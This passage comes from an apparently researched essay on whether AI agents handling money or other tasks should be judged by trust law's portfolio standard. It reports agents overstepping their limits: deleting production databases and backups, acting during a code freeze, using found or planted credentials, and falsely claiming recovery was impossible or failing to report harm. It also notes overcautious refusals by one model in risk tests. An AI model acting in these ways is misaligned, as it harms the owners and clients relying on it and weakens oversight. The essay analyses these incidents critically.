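The correlation between accounts depends partly on how similarly the AI agents managing them behave. Copies of one model that read the same news will tend to reach similar conclusions. Using different models helps only somewhat, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

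*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a similar finding that ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7 in the formula for equal holdings.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant study for investors. It tested seven models on 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each response explained by the gap between price and true value. What remained was more strongly correlated between more capable models, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. Seven models make only 21 pairs, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of a shared company, such as the one Kim and colleagues found. Averaging over any number of models could reduce the variance of this remainder only from 0.021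 to about 0.010, so a client who spread money across many AI advisers would remove at most about half of that variance.

The same study also simulated a market in one asset, whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. The price followed the true value more closely when AI traders replaced traders who bought and sold at random. Similar behavior is useful when the agents are right. In another test, every agent received eight pieces of commentary each round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30% too high. With only AI traders in the market, the price was on average five to seven times as far from the true value as it had been with random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the commentary was neutral.

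This was a harsh test because the commentary instructed the agents throughout to trade on the lower figure, and no trader in the market had better information. A real market has participants who profit from correcting such errors. Still, the study shows that adding more agents gives no protection against a mistake they all take from the same source.

### What financial authorities have said

Regulators' main worry is herding, in which many investors make the same trade at the same time. In February 2025 Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said that generative AI could "lead to herding behavior and the concentration of risk", according to Treasury & Risk's *AI's speed presents risks to financial markets* (2025). The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national authorities, warned in a 2026 consultation that shared models and data could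 make institutions' behavior more correlated, as The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports.

The Bank of England has been the most insistent about the risk of agents acting alike. Its deputy governor Sarah Breeden said in June 2026 that trading agents could amplify volatility if they reacted in unison, and that they might need new regulation (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). In November its Financial Policy Committee examined what might happen to markets when many agents respond to similar information (Business Quarter, 2026, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*). Jonathan Hall, a committee member, said agents might also collude and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

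These are warnings about what could happen. Barr said on November 16 that traders did not yet widely use generative AI for autonomous trading, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). The survey *Agentic Trading* (2026) describes crashes caused by similar agents only as "mechanistically plausible". The August letter from the Financial Stability Board's chair to G20 finance ministers, as the FSB (2026) summarized it, concentrated on cyber risk and borrowing rather than herding. But in the Flash Crash of 2010, simpler trading programs together helped to briefly erase nearly $1 trillion of market value.

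### What a duty to one client misses

The limits suggested for the $100,000 account could cause herding. Suppose one model runs 100,000 such accounts, each with $60,000 in a stock fund and a volatility limit of 9.6%. In a crisis the fund's volatility doubles from 16% to 32%. To stay within the limit, each account has to halve its holding, and together they sell $3 billion of shares, perhaps within an hour. The sales push prices down and volatility up, which forces more sales. An auditor who checked every account would find that each had followed its rules. Using several models would not help, because the limit forces the sale whatever the model's forecast.

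The clients would also get different prices. If the fund falls by 5% while the accounts are selling, the first account receives $30,000 and the last receives about $28,500. The UPIA requires a trustee to be impartial among the beneficiaries of one trust, but it gives no guidance on which of 100,000 separate clients should sell first.

Thoma's two perspectives may agree here. She points out that when people's choices affect one another, as when every driver wants a clear road, each person can have reason to accept a common rule. A developer could spread the sales over ten days and explain this to clients when they sign up. Each client would be above the limit for a few days, but would probably get a better price than if everyone sold together. Any one client would still do best by selling before the others, and a developer can slow down only its own agents. If a rival's agents sell immediately,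 the clients who waited lose, so a rule for all developers would have to come from a regulator.

Even a duty to a single client sometimes requires information about the others. The suggested limits allow up to $5,000 in any one company. If all 100,000 accounts hold that much of the same company, together they own $500 million of it. Suppose $50 million of the shares change hands each day, and the agents can sell a tenth of that without moving the price much. Selling everything would then take 100 trading days, even though each client's statement shows a small holding that looks easy to sell. A developer should therefore add up its agents' holdings across all accounts and cap the total, which protects each client as well as the market.

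Bank deposits are a harder case. Barr warned that agents might notice signs of strain at a bank and move their clients' money automatically, leaving banks and regulators less time to respond. Suppose an agent looks after $400,000 that a client keeps in one American bank, where insurance covers only $250,000. At the first credible rumor of trouble, a prudent agent would move at least the uninsured $150,000, because the client gains nothing by waiting and could lose a lot. If 100,000 agents do the same at that bank, $15 billion leaves within minutes. Even a sound bank might fail, because it has lent out most of its deposits and can't call the loans back that quickly. None of those agents would have broken the prudent investor rule.

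## How AI agents have behaved when given money

Consumers can now let AI agents trade and make purchases with real money. Robinhood lets a customer's agent trade in a separate brokerage account. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can make purchases through whatever accounts a user connects, Fortune reported in December 2026. Meta's Muse competes with Dots, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse, according to CNA.

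A trustee reviewing an AI agent would want to know whether it takes risk that suits the client and whether it manages the account as one portfolio. Researchers have studied agents' attitudes to risk mainly through hypothetical gambles, and their portfolio management mainly with simulated money.

### How steady is a model's attitude to risk?

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, offered models a choice between a gamble and a sure amount. In the basic version, the gamble pays 20 tokens or nothing with equal chance, an average of 10, and the sure amount ranges from 5 to 15. A model that prefers a sure 8 tokens to the gamble gives up 2 tokens of expected value for certainty. A risk-neutral model switches from the gamble to the sure amount between 9 and 10 tokens, which is recorded as a switching point of 9.5.

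They asked four models from 2026 the same question many times, changing the wording, the order of the options and the format of the answer. The switching points of GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash barely moved. That of Claude Opus 5 moved by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw all the sure amounts together or one at a time. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 the most stable of the four, but its figures show the opposite.)

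The size of the gamble mattered more. In this version the gamble paid either half or one and a half times its average value, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. The table shows roughly how much of that average each model would give up for a guaranteed payment. The last two columns are for the token gamble and show where each model switched when deciding for itself and for a person.

| Model | Given up at $10 | Given up at $10 million | Switching point, for itself | Switching point, for a person |
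|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 15% | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 8% | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | near 0% | near 0% | 10.4 | 9.6 |

Sonnet 5 would take about $7.6 million for certain over an even chance of $5 million or $15 million. Becoming more cautious as the stakes rise may be right for a client with modest savings, who could be ruined by a gamble over millions but not by one over $10. But the question included no information about anyone's wealth, so the models were not responding to a client's capacity for loss. A principal who tests an agent with $1,000 and then gives it a retirement account may also find that it handles the larger sum quite differently.

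Five of the nine models in the study distinguished between deciding for themselves, for a person and for another AI system, and all five were at least as cautious for a person as for the other two. Kimi K3 showed the largest difference, switching at 9.6 tokens for itself and 7.8 for a person. The prompt asked the model to estimate the person's preferences but did not describe the person, so this caution was based on a guess about people in general. The same level of caution would be too high for the young heir and possibly too low for the widow.

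In one of the study's realistic scenarios, which is close to a trustee's work, the model manages a pension fund for schoolteachers. It must choose between a fund that returns a steady 5.5% a year for a decade (the researchers varied this figure) and one that returns either 12% or 2%, with equal chance. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which were close to risk-neutral in nearly every other scenario, became strongly risk-averse here. A sample answer from Opus 5 gave "fiduciary duty and the prudent investor standard" as a reason for choosing the steady fund. It added that a mixture of the two funds would probably be better than either, which is how a trustee should think about the choice. The answer shows that the model is familiar with the standard, though a model's stated reasons are not always what produced its answer.

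Outside that scenario, newer models tend to ignore the circumstances more. Mikaelson and colleagues compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families, and in six the newer one chose the option with the higher expected value more often. The older models could also calculate the expected value, but the story around the numbers influenced them more. Among answers that followed the expected value, the share that never discussed the scenario rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. An agent that considers only the expected value would not take into account that the client needs the money next summer.

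Claude Opus 5.5 had the opposite fault. It refused to answer so often that the researchers left it out of the main analysis. It refused 69% of the token gambles on behalf of a person. In a scenario about an AI system's autonomy, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first. An agent that behaved this way with an investment account would leave the money where it was.

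All these gambles had even odds, and no real money depended on the answers. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that the results may not predict what a model does when it acts on its own.

### Defaults, instructions and stated feelings

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, gave twelve models a choice that looks more like investing. Each menu described two portfolios by their expected return and volatility, and the model had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. The models included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and several small open models. Buchanan and Foster then found the value of β that best fitted each model's choices in the formula

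value = μ - β(σ² + μ²)

Here μ is the expected return and σ the volatility, both in percent. A higher β means more aversion to risk. Every model had a positive β, but the highest, 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B, was nearly four times the lowest, 0.0031 for Qwen3 8B.

Suppose portfolio A has an expected return of 8% and a volatility of 10%, and portfolio B has 14% and 30%. The term in brackets is 164 for A and 1,096 for B. With Qwen's β, A scores 7.5 and B scores 10.6, so B ranks higher. With Ministral's β, A scores 6.1 and B scores 1.5, so A ranks higher. A client who expressed no preference about risk could get either portfolio, depending on which model the agent used.

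The same model could also recommend either portfolio to the same client. When Buchanan and Foster presented the same facts in a compact layout, Ministral's β fell to 0.0043, which makes B worth more than A. The estimate for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002, which is almost risk-neutral. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others also changed how strongly models preferred one of the original two. But no model favored a portfolio with both a lower return and higher volatility, so the problem was how much risk they took for a given return.

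This universal risk aversion seems to conflict with the results of *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, where the newest models were nearly risk-neutral. The difference is probably due in part to Buchanan and Foster testing mostly older or smaller models and not letting them reason. Mikaelson and colleagues found that older OpenAI models moved closer to risk neutrality when prompted to explain their thinking before answering. If reasoning has this effect, an agent's attitude to risk could depend on how long it thinks before a trade, which few clients would expect or want.

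Training can set the level more precisely. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B toward a β of 0.0045 and measured 0.0046 on menus it had not seen. A second version, with a target of 0.0001, measured 0.00009. Instructions gave less control in the 2025 study by Wang and colleagues, whose best training method matched a chosen attitude to risk on 85% to 98% of new gambles. The training data consisted of financial gambles, and training changed answers about financial risks much more than answers about health or ethics.

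Wang and colleagues gave six small open models a financial planners' questionnaire on risk tolerance, but the scores were a weak guide to the models' choices. With neutral instructions, all six scored between 23 and 28, which counts as average tolerance. Their choices between gambles differed much more. The best formula predicted 94% of the choices of one Llama model, but only 60% of those of a reasoning model built on another version of Llama. A principal would therefore learn little about an agent's trades from an average score on the questionnaire.

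Asking a model how losses would feel is not a reliable way to predict the risks it will take. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked ten models to rate how gains and losses of up to £12 would feel, and to choose between gambles and sure amounts over similar sums. When the models rated each outcome separately, eight of the nine chat models rated gains more intensely than equal losses, whereas people's choices usually give more weight to losses. This asymmetry was mostly absent from the models' own choices, and their ratings did not reliably explain those choices better than the amounts of money did. The results were similar when the outcomes were changes in a share price.

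### Can agents run a portfolio?

In 2025, three groups tested language models as investors with simulated money. *STOCKBENCH* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gave each of 13 models $100,000 to trade once a day in 20 large American companies. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) had 21 models divide an account among 15 American stocks and cash, using live prices. It also ran them on Polymarket, where people bet on events such as a recession or a ceasefire. *When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduced Agent Market Arena, in which four agent designs, each running on five models, traded two stocks and two cryptocurrencies. The table gives only the Tesla results from that study.

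| Test | Period in 2025 | Range of returns | Range of largest falls from a peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, twenty stocks | March 3 to June 30 | -2.8% to 2.5% | 11.2% to 14.9% |
| The same stocks, bought equally and held | March 3 to June 30 | 0.4% | 15.2% |
| Yu and colleagues, fifteen stocks and cash | August 18 to October 24 | 1.8% to 6.3% | 1.8% to 3.5% |
| Yu and colleagues, Polymarket | August 18 to October 24 | -57.6% to 20.5% | 7.5% to 72.1% |
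| Qian and colleagues, Tesla only | August 1 to September 30 | -38.7% to 40.8% | 4.4% to 38.7% |
| Tesla, bought and held | August 1 to September 30 | 46.9% | 6.3% |

According to the abstract of *STOCKBENCH*, most models struggled to beat buying and holding, but eight of the thirteen earned a higher return. Two versions of Qwen3-235B earned the most, at 2.5% and 2.4%, while GPT-5 earned 0.3%. All thirteen also had smaller falls than the passive portfolio. This could reflect good risk management, or some agents may have bought later, since they started in cash while the passive portfolio was fully invested from the first day.

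The advantage was also small enough that trading costs could have erased it, and the test did not include any. If each sale and each purchase cost 0.1% of the amount traded, an agent that replaced 13% of its account every day would have paid about 2.1% of the account over the 82 trading days, as much as the best model's lead over the passive portfolio. Most of this research has the same weakness. *CLQT* (2026), a newer benchmark that does include costs, cites an audit of 77 studies of AI trading. The audit found that only one of the nineteen main studies that let agents trade continuously reported how it had modeled transaction costs.

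Agent Market Arena shows that knowing which model an agent uses can reveal little about how well it will invest. GPT-4.1 earned 40.8% on Tesla in one agent design and lost 38.7% in another. A third design lost 29.15% whichever of the five models it used. None of the twenty combinations of design and model beat buying and holding Tesla, although many beat buying and holding BioMarin, a drug company whose shares fell. Qian and colleagues nonetheless conclude that agents can consistently beat buying and holding. The test also scored each asset separately, much as courts once judged trustees' investments.

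*LiveTradeBench* is closer to what a trustee does, because each agent had to set its whole portfolio, including cash. In late August, when technology shares rose, the average share of cash across the 21 accounts fell from 17% to 7.5% within four trading days. On October 10, when Tesla fell by more than 5% and Nvidia by more than 4%, most agents moved money back into cash. The agents saw their holdings, prices and news, and had no client whose needs could have changed. In effect, their tolerance for risk rose after gains and fell after losses, which is the opposite of rebalancing to a fixed target. Gemini 2.5 Pro held a lot of cash before October 10 and lost the least that day, but it had the second-lowest return over the full period.

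The results were worse on Polymarket, where 17 of the 21 models lost money. The Qwen3-235B version that reasons at length lost 57.6%, and GPT-4.1, the best performer on stocks, lost 33.7%. An agent could have avoided most of this risk by buying equal numbers of "yes" and "no" shares in the same question, since each pair always pays a dollar. Models with higher scores for general ability did no better on stocks and tended to do worse on Polymarket.

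These were all models from 2025, and far more capable ones have since replaced them. The 2026 evidence on real trading is thin. The largest record comes from *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026). In February and March 2026, 3,505 Qwen3-235B agents, each running a user-funded account, traded twelve memecoins (cryptocurrencies with no business behind them) with real money for 21 days. From June to August, a second group traded contracts for betting on cryptocurrency prices, mostly in simulated accounts of $10,000. Neither group showed any ability to predict which way prices would move. The second group lost money and did worse than a comparison group of ordinary retail traders.

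*Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a trading system's simulated account gained 34.5% between March 11 and August 28, 2026, while a fund tracking the S&P 500 gained 14.4%. The account also had a larger fall than the fund during that period. More importantly, it ran on fixed fallback rules instead of the language models the system was designed around, so its returns are almost no evidence of how those models invest. In replays with the language models switched on, holding a constant share of cash earned about as much as letting the system's view of the market set the share.

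Even a real gain over the index may come only from taking more risk. Investors call the return for bearing market risk beta and any return beyond it alpha. The title of a November 2026 benchmark, *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, suggests that the agents' returns come from market risk. An account with 1.5 times the market's exposure should gain about 15% when the market gains 10%, so the extra 5% is not evidence of skill.

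### Why a few months cannot show skill

The stock results in *LiveTradeBench* show how large a gap between accounts luck alone can produce. The 21 accounts earned 3.6% on average over fifty trading days, with a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. GPT-4.1 came first with 6.25%, about 2.6 points above the average.

Suppose that no model had any skill. The accounts had a typical volatility of 10.5% a year, and all of them drew on the same fifteen stocks, so assume that each had a correlation of 0.96 with the group's average. The yearly gap between an account and the average then has a standard deviation of

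10.5 × √(2 × (1 - 0.96)) ≈ 3 points

Standard deviation grows with the square root of time, so an annual figure of 3 points would come to 3 × √(50/252), or about 1.3 points, over the test's 50 trading days. Yu and colleagues' results show the same spread. The luckiest of 21 accounts would on average finish about 1.9 standard deviations above the rest, a lead of 2.5 points, and GPT-4.1 led by 2.6.

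The results look the same as they would if the models had no skill, though they don't prove that the models had none. In the earlier example, a system that beat the market by 2 points a year needed 100 years to rule out luck, with a standard deviation of 10 points in the yearly gap. Here the standard deviation is only 3 points. The time needed is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so an agent with the same advantage over the group would need 9 years. Even then, it would pass the test only about half the time, because bad luck can hide skill. If the principal picks the best of 21 agents after seeing their results, the lead has to be about 2.8 standard errors instead of 2, which would take 18 years.

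Running more copies of an agent does not shorten the track record needed to judge it. Chen and colleagues ran each model three times and averaged the results, which reduces the randomness in the model's answers. But all three runs covered the same months in spring 2025, so a strategy that happened to suit that period would look good in every run. Developers also replace their leading models within months, so no current model will have a nine-year record.

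Measuring an agent's risk takes much less time than measuring its skill. The standard error of a volatility estimate is roughly the volatility divided by √(2n), where n is the number of days. For an account with a volatility of 10.5%, fifty days give an error of about one point. So a client can learn from a two-month trial whether an agent is taking about 10% or about 20% risk, but not whether the agent is any good, or how it would behave in a crash if none occurred. Such a trial suits the prudent investor rule well, since a trustee has to choose a suitable level of risk but does not have to beat the market.

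### Losses that a portfolio review would and would not catch

The Polymarket losses were foreseeable from the portfolio. The account that lost 57.6% had an annual volatility of 167%, more than seventeen times the 9.6% limit calculated for the $100,000 account. A program that enforced that limit would have blocked most of those positions without forecasting a recession or a ceasefire. It would also block most positions in an account that can hold only memecoins. If such an account held someone's savings, the choice of market would be imprudent before the agent made its first trade.

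Lobstar Wilde, the trading bot that gave away $441,000 by mistake, is a harder case. Its account seems to have been entirely in one cryptocurrency, so a portfolio review in January would have found a serious lack of diversification, but that was not the fault that emptied the account.

A check on the payment could have worked if it treated the payment as a change to the portfolio and compared the account's value before and after. It would have had to examine the actual order, because the bot described the payment as a small donation. A check that looked only at volatility would have allowed the transfer, since an empty account has no volatility.

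A portfolio review is likely to miss smaller mistakes. If the bot had sent $4,000 by mistake, the account would have lost less than 1%, and a volatile holding can lose that much in an hour. Portfolio-level evaluation is designed to allow individual losses, but a payment to the wrong person is not an investment, so nothing elsewhere in the account can justify it. Trustees catch such errors by matching each payment to the instruction that authorized it, and an agent's principal can do the same with software that reads the bank's records instead of the agent's.

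## Where the standard fails outside finance

Most of the work AI agents do is not investing. They write software, answer patients' messages and drive cars, and developers usually report the results as an overall figure, such as tasks completed or crashes per million miles. A court now lets a trustee's good overall result make up for a few bad investments. Whether it is fair to judge AI agents the same way depends on how closely their work resembles investing.

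Portfolio-level evaluation makes sense for money because investing usually meets six conditions:

1. Gains and losses share a unit. A gain of $7,000 and a loss of $5,000 add up to a gain of $2,000.
2. The people who bear the losses also receive the gains, or agreed to the risk. A widow whose trust owns the shares that fell also owns the ones that rose.
3. People can recover from the losses. A trust that drops by 10% can earn the money back.
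4. Somebody can estimate the chances and the correlations. Markets supply decades of prices, even if the estimates are often poor.
5. Extra risk earns extra return. Investors accept market risk only for a higher expected return.
6. No single act is off limits in itself. A trustee may buy any type of investment that suits the trust.

Some investing does not meet these conditions either, because one client's gains do not help another and an account that falls to zero cannot recover. Other kinds of work meet fewer of them.

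| Condition | Coding agent | Medical triage agent | Driverless cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared unit | Partly: work saved against records lost | Only by putting a price on health | Yes: injuries against injuries |
| Same people gain and lose | No: customers suffer the outage | Only if the agent serves every group equally well | Mostly on city streets, less so on freeways |
| Recoverable losses | Only if a backup survives | Often not | Not deaths or serious injuries |
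| Known chances and correlations | Poorly | Fairly well | Well on city streets, poorly on freeways |
| Extra risk earns extra return | No | Up to a point | Hardly |
| Nothing off limits | No | No | No |

### One deleted database

In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the live production database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental companies. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the same command wiped the backups, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* reports that the disruption lasted more than 30 hours and halted operations at some of PocketOS's clients.

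Suppose a similar agent completes 600 tasks in a year, and each saves its company $100 of work. One deletion then costs the company $20,000 in repairs. The company is still $40,000 ahead, and a manager who looked only at that total would keep the agent. But suppose the outage also costs 200 client companies $500 each. They lose $100,000 in total and get none of the savings. If the company compensates them, its total becomes a loss of $60,000.

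PocketOS got its data back because its hosting provider, Railway, had backups. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) describes two earlier deletions that ended similarly. In July 2025 an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a production database and told the owner that recovery was impossible, but Replit's platform restored the data. In February 2026 an agent working for DataTalks.Club deleted a database and its automatic snapshots, and Amazon's support staff found an internal copy. In each case a copy survived where the agent could not reach it. Owners do not always recover their work. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes a finished season that could not air.

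Whether a deletion is recoverable depends largely on the system around the agent. Kaya and colleagues gave six small open models tasks with hidden hazards on nine database systems. With default settings, the agents permanently destroyed protected records in none of 432 trials on Apache Cassandra, which saves a copy before it drops a table, and in 15% of trials on MySQL and SQLite. More than half of all losses involved only a backup copy of one table, and the MySQL figure is probably too high because the test had purged a log from which an owner might have rebuilt the data. In a separate test on four systems, scripts rather than AI models made the mistakes, and the vendors' recommended minimum backups undid every loss of protected records.

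The chance that an AI agent will cause harm is harder to estimate than the chance that a share price will fall. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) replayed ten real incidents with two commercial agents, OpenAI's Codex CLI running GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6. In nine of the ten, neither agent caused harm in any of its 27 sessions. This is only limited evidence that the agents are safe, because an agent that caused harm one time in ten would still get through 27 independent sessions without harm about 6% of the time. In the remaining incident, both agents repeated the original deletion in every session, and neither noticed that a file that had passed the user's own check was a placeholder. If a thousand companies had files in that state, copies of either agent might delete them at all thousand.

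Keeping out malicious users doesn't avoid the problem, either. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) collected 547 confirmed failures of coding agents and found that the most consequential ones happened during ordinary tasks. Agents' own reports are also sometimes incomplete or missing. When Kaya and colleagues' agents did harm, they failed to describe it properly in at least a fifth of the trials, usually because they had used up their 15 steps before writing a report.

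The company gains almost nothing from letting an agent delete things instantly. After the PocketOS incident, Railway changed its system to delay deletions, and an agent can still do nearly all its useful work under that restriction. The risk of instant deletion is therefore uncompensated, like the risk of owning too few stocks.

Two of the agents also acted without permission. Replit's agent acted during a code freeze, when the owner had ruled out any changes. PocketOS's agent used an access token it found in an unrelated file. Kaya and colleagues planted an administrator's credentials in a database to test how often agents would use them, and one small model did so in 20 of the 70 trials in which it saw them. A human contractor who did this would be at fault even if nothing broke, and having completed 600 tasks would not excuse it.

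The total is still relevant to whether the company should keep using the agent for similar tasks, but not to whether the agent should be able to delete a database.

### A triage agent

A medical triage agent reads a patient's description of symptoms and decides how soon the patient needs care. Suppose it handles 10,000 messages, 100 of them from people with a real emergency, and the clinic can choose between two settings.

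| | Cautious setting | Economical setting |
|---|---|---|
| Patients sent to the emergency room | 1,500 | 400 |
| False alarms among them | 1,402 | 306 |
| Emergencies missed | 2 | 6 |

If each false alarm costs $1,000, the economical setting saves $1,096,000 and misses four more emergencies. The clinic can weigh the savings against the misses only by putting a price on health, as governments routinely do. The US Department of Transportation values the prevention of one death at around $13 million when it assesses safety rules. If one missed emergency in ten is fatal, the four extra misses cause 0.4 deaths on average, valued at about $5.2 million, so the cautious setting is much better.

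That price is based on what people will give up to avoid a small risk, so it can help the clinic choose a setting beforehand. It does not mean that savings on other patients can make up for a death afterwards.

A less cautious setting gives the clinic fewer false alarms in return for more danger, whereas an incompetent agent both misses more emergencies and raises more false alarms. The clinic can estimate the error rates fairly well from thousands of messages if it finds out what happened to the patients it told to wait. It has to estimate them again after every update, because a new version that misreads chest pain will misread it for everyone.

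Any patient might have an emergency or be waiting behind false alarms, so judging the agent by totals can serve them all, unless it works worse for some of them. Suppose patients writing in a second language send 1,000 of the messages, including 10 of the emergencies, and under the economical setting the agent misses 4 of those 10 but only 2 of the other 90. It still catches 94% of emergencies overall, but only 60% in the second-language group, which sends a tenth of the messages and suffers two-thirds of the misses.

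Some acts are wrong even if they improve the overall outcome. Benthall and Shekman list the prudent investor rule among the fiduciary duties of trustees and investment advisers, while for health care they list confidentiality and informed consent. An agent that falsely told worried patients that a nurse had read their messages might well prevent some unnecessary visits, but it would have obtained the patients' cooperation by deceiving them. The law requires nearly every American hospital with an emergency department to screen anyone who arrives and asks for treatment, so an agent there could not turn someone away at the door to shorten the wait for others.

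### Driverless cars

Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, has a stronger case for being judged on its total results, because its gains and losses can both be counted in injuries. According to company figures reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. They also had 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death and 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians.

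On November 11, 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred the same cars from the state's freeways. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) gives the department's reasons. On November 5, three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another had tried to get past Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. Waymo had stopped its freeway service after similar incidents in May and made corrections, but these had not solved the problem. The department called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety", although Waymo said that the construction incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets but continued to run on city streets, where it provides more than half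 a million rides a week.

Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, had made the case for the total that July in the association's *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026). He says that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting human drivers who kill more than 36,000 people a year in the United States. He wants regulators to rely on data from millions of miles and not overreact to "a single viral video". A regulator who ignores the total can do great harm without seeing it, because people injured by human drivers after a ban cannot know that a robotaxi would have missed them.

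Adkins was responding to a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers on crashes that people would normally report to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). That was 68% fewer than the roughly 200 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. The reduction varied from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

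But The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that the study contained no freeway driving, and that freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes. The newspaper also pointed out that robotaxis often run empty, which lowers the number of people who can be hurt in a crash. A low overall crash rate can include a high rate in one setting. Suppose that 10 million of the 270 million miles had been on freeways, and that the cars had twice as many injury crashes as human drivers there and 89% fewer everywhere else. If human drivers crashed equally often in both settings, the cars would still have had 82% fewer injury crashes overall.

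Past driving records can also mislead. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT who studies automated vehicles, told Fortune that Waymo keeps changing its software and cars, so its record may not reflect how its current cars drive. Reimer thinks robotaxis will need to be "magnitudes safer" than people to expand.

Single incidents can reveal a fault that the total is too broad to show. If three robotaxis stray into construction zones on the same day, the likely cause is a fault in software that the whole fleet shares, whereas one human driver's mistake reveals little about other drivers. The lack of injuries is weak reassurance, because a car that drives into a closure creates nearly the same danger whether or not a worker happens to be standing there.

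The workers are also poorly placed to share in the gains. A pedestrian downtown benefits each time a robotaxi replaces a worse human driver, at least if the passenger would otherwise have gone by car and not by bus. Workers behind the barriers relied on them to keep out all traffic, and a car that enters the closure brings that danger back. Entering has almost no benefit, so this is another uncompensated risk.

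California's own rules combine both standards. *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026) reports that, under regulations the department approved in April, companies must complete 50,000 miles of testing in ordinary cars at each phase and present a structured argument that the vehicles are safe before they can get a permit. The regulations also let emergency officials electronically order a company to clear its cars from an area within two minutes. The regulator can restrict or suspend the permit of a company whose cars do not comply, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, and need not wait for the annual crash figures.

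The freeway ban therefore seems reasonable on the evidence, because it applies where the overall figure is least informative and leaves alone the streets where the record is strong. The drawback is that some passengers will ride on freeways with human drivers instead. Whether that is more dangerous depends on Waymo's freeway crash rate, which can't be determined from the overall figure.

### Limits on the portfolio test in trust law

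Trust law has always limited the portfolio test to some of a trustee's decisions. Under section 2(b) of the UPIA, the test covers "investment and management decisions respecting individual assets". The official comment that the Maine Legislature reprinted illustrates the limit with a second mortgage on the trustee's own land. If the mortgage pays 8% when similar loans pay 7%, and the trust is large and well diversified, the loan would improve the portfolio. The act no longer bans second mortgages, but the trustee is still in breach because the trustee is the borrower.

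The duty of loyalty covers more than personal gain. Under the comments, a trustee may not sell trust property to help the buyer, or accept lower returns for a social cause that the beneficiaries have not chosen. The drafters treat loyalty as part of prudence, so a trustee can't defend a disloyal act as prudent. Benthall and Shekman also list duties that don't concern the choice of investments, such as keeping records and keeping trust property separate. A trustee who puts a widow's money into a personal bank account violates the duty to keep it separate, even if that account pays more interest.

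The test also covers only what a trustee owes the beneficiaries, so it does not protect anyone else. Suppose a trust owns an apartment building, and the trustee saves $30,000 by leaving broken fire alarms unrepaired. If there is no fire, the beneficiaries are better off. Building codes and negligence law protect the tenants, and if an injured tenant sues, the trustee cannot use the profits on the trust's shares as a defense. Even between trustee and beneficiary, a court will not let gains offset losses from a separate breach.

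A developer who defends a deleted database or a breached road closure by pointing to good overall results is therefore claiming a broader defense than a trustee would have. The rental companies and the construction workers are in the same position as the tenants, because the agent was never working for them.

### Imposing risk on other people

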